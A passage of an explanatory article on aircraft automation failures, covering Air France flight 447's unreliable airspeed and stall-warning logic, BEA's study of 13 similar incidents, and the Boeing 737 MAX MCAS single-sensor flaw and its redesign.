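The captain had left for his rest period about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots were in the cockpit.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A warning sounds, and the copilot at the controls takes over |
| 2 s | The aircraft has rolled 8.4 degrees to the right in a gust |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds for about a second |
| 11 s | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
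| 31 s | The speed on the left display is right again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 min | All three displayed speeds agree |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The first warning indicated that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. The false speeds were much less noticeable than the disconnection. More messages appeared on a central screen with room for seven lines, and one copilot read them out in no clear order. BEA considers the crew's surprise normal and not specific to these pilots, who had been concentrating on the turbulence ahead.

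The copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. In a simulation without his stick movements, the aircraft gradually rolled left but changed little in pitch or altitude. So the copilots needed to make only small corrections for the first minute, but they had to recognise this at night, within seconds, after hours of automatic flight.

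The procedure for unreliable airspeed required the crew to switch off the automatic functions and set a known pitch angle and thrust. The copilots never connected the loss of airspeed readings with this procedure, although both had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous year's training. BEA also points to a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude. It attributes the accident to a chain of events, including the copilot's control movements and the crew's failure to recognise the stall, so the poor handover was only part of the cause.

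The false speeds also continued to affect the stall warning, which triggers at an angle of attack that depends on the measured speed. At very low measured speeds, this threshold rose to about 10 degrees, which probably cut off the first warnings several seconds early.

Later, the stall warning stopped in the middle of the stall, soon after the captain returned, because the system abstains when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The software then treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and turns the warning off to prevent false alarms. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. The pilots had no easy way to tell whether silence meant that the stall was over or that the system lacked valid data. A separate signal for "no valid reading" would have removed the ambiguity, though another message might not have helped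 an already overloaded crew.

### Crews that kept control

BEA studied 13 other flights on which A330s or similar A340s temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, but every aircraft stayed within its safe speed and altitude limits. Apart from deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. All 13 crews were later able to use the autopilot again.

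The crews managed this without following the official procedure, as far as the recordings and their own accounts show. Four crews didn't identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. Nine of the flights had stall warnings, and on five of those the crew descended after a warning. The pilots generally concentrated on flying the aircraft, and either held the usual cruising attitude or descended to gain a larger margin.

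On a TAM flight in 2003, the pilots reacted much like the copilot on flight 447. They pulled the nose up as far as 13 degrees and set off the stall warning several times. But they responded to the warnings by pushing the nose down firmly, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

These 13 flights show that a sudden handover can work, but not how often it fails. BEA chose them because crew reports and recorded data were available, and it knew of several others with too little information to study. Even if the 13 were a random sample, 13 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence.

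They also show a weakness in the voting rule. On seven of the flights, the crew switched an autopilot back on during the event. In two of those cases, two wrong speeds agreed, and the computers accepted them because a comparison can't detect an error that the sensors share. An autopilot using such speeds could move the controls in a way that doesn't suit the aircraft's real speed.

### MCAS and the single sensor

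The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains the purpose of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) in a review of the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines are larger than those of the previous 737 and are mounted higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, they make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS corrects this by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to go down and the pilot has to pull harder to raise it. It works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up.

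The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. A full command could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

The pilots could turn the stabilizer back with a switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the sensor reading was still high, another command followed five seconds later. Each command turned the stabilizer further, whatever its position. If MCAS turned it 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot turned it back only 1.5, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees from its starting position after four rounds. In the accidents, the movements added up until the pilots could no longer compensate by pulling on the control column.

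Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA reports that Indonesian investigators found a repair had left the replacement sensor wrongly calibrated and nobody had noticed. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The Ethiopian investigation was still open when the FAA published its review, but flight data from both accidents showed each crew struggling with the effects of a single faulty sensor.

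The aircraft checked its sensors for electrical faults. It could detect a broken circuit and mark the reading as failed, but a bent or badly calibrated sensor can have intact wiring, so the aircraft labelled its readings "valid". The FAA calls such data "valid erroneous". As with a misread Sudoku clue, the check covered the data's form but not its accuracy. Comparing the readings with those from the other sensor could have revealed the error.

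The cockpit displays could already compare the sensor readings and show an alert when they disagreed. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. In any case, MCAS didn't use the comparison.

### Relying on the pilots

The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same kind of fault on its previous flight. That crew used two cut-out switches to stop the electric motor that turns the stabilizer. This also disabled MCAS, and they flew on to their destination. The FAA concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness could sort out the failure scenario". Nine days after the crash, the agency ordered crews to follow a revised procedure while it worked with Boeing to find a permanent fix.

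The evidence for that conclusion was weak, because only one of the two crews that had faced the fault in that aircraft had kept control. The Ethiopian crash came about four months later.

The FAA then set a stricter requirement. After any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The rule accounts for pilots who are surprised or slow to find the cause, as the copilots of flight 447 were.

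### The redesigned MCAS

The new software compares both sensors once the pilots have retracted the flaps:

| Readings | Response of the redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| Both valid and no more than 5.5 degrees apart | It works normally |
| Both valid but more than 5.5 degrees apart for a set time | It switches off for the rest of the flight |
| One marked as failed because of an electrical fault | It continues with the other sensor alone |
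| Both valid and wrong by the same amount | It detects no disagreement and may act on the false value |

The limit of 5.5 degrees is a compromise. The sensors sit on opposite sides of the aircraft, so their readings differ somewhat even when both work properly, and a much lower limit would often make MCAS abstain needlessly. A much higher limit could let it act on false data.

Within the limit, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its own previous result. If the previous result was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 8, the new result is 4. While the angle is rising, the result therefore follows the lower sensor, so one sensor that reads a few degrees too high can't trigger MCAS early by itself.

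In the third row of the table, MCAS again relies on one sensor. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. Boeing also limited the damage a false reading can do. MCAS can now give only one command, of up to 2.5 degrees, when the measured angle becomes high, and cannot give another until the angle has dropped and become high again. A limit on the total movement also lets the pilots hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

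Another new check compares the stabilizer commands of the two flight control computers. Both computers use the same sensor data for this comparison, so the check detects a fault in a computer but not a false sensor reading.

According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the compulsory changes also include a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors. The alert appears when their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, whether or not the airline has bought the gauge.

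### The cost of switching off

When the redesigned MCAS abstains, a warning light comes on, but the pilots have no immediate task because they are already flying by hand. The aircraft feels different only in unusual situations, such as a very tight turn or the approach to a stall. In the terms of Chow's rule, the penalty for abstaining is small. It was much larger on flight 447, where the autopilot had been flying and its disconnection left a surprised copilot to fly by hand.

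This difference doesn't mean that the A330's autopilot should have stayed on. On two of BEA's 13 flights, the automatic thrust control stayed connected while the speed readings were unreliable, and engine speed swung between 48% and 100%. Both flights ended safely, but they show that the system could respond badly to false readings.

The accidents suggest that comparing sensors can stop a system from acting on false data, and that safety then depends on who or what takes over. They can't show which approach causes fewer accidents overall, because the aircraft, sensors and failures were all different, and investigators study a crash far more closely than a flight on which a check worked. Boeing also changed the sensor comparison, the limits on MCAS, the alerts and the pilots' training at the same time, so even a perfect safety record since then wouldn't show how much the comparison contributed.
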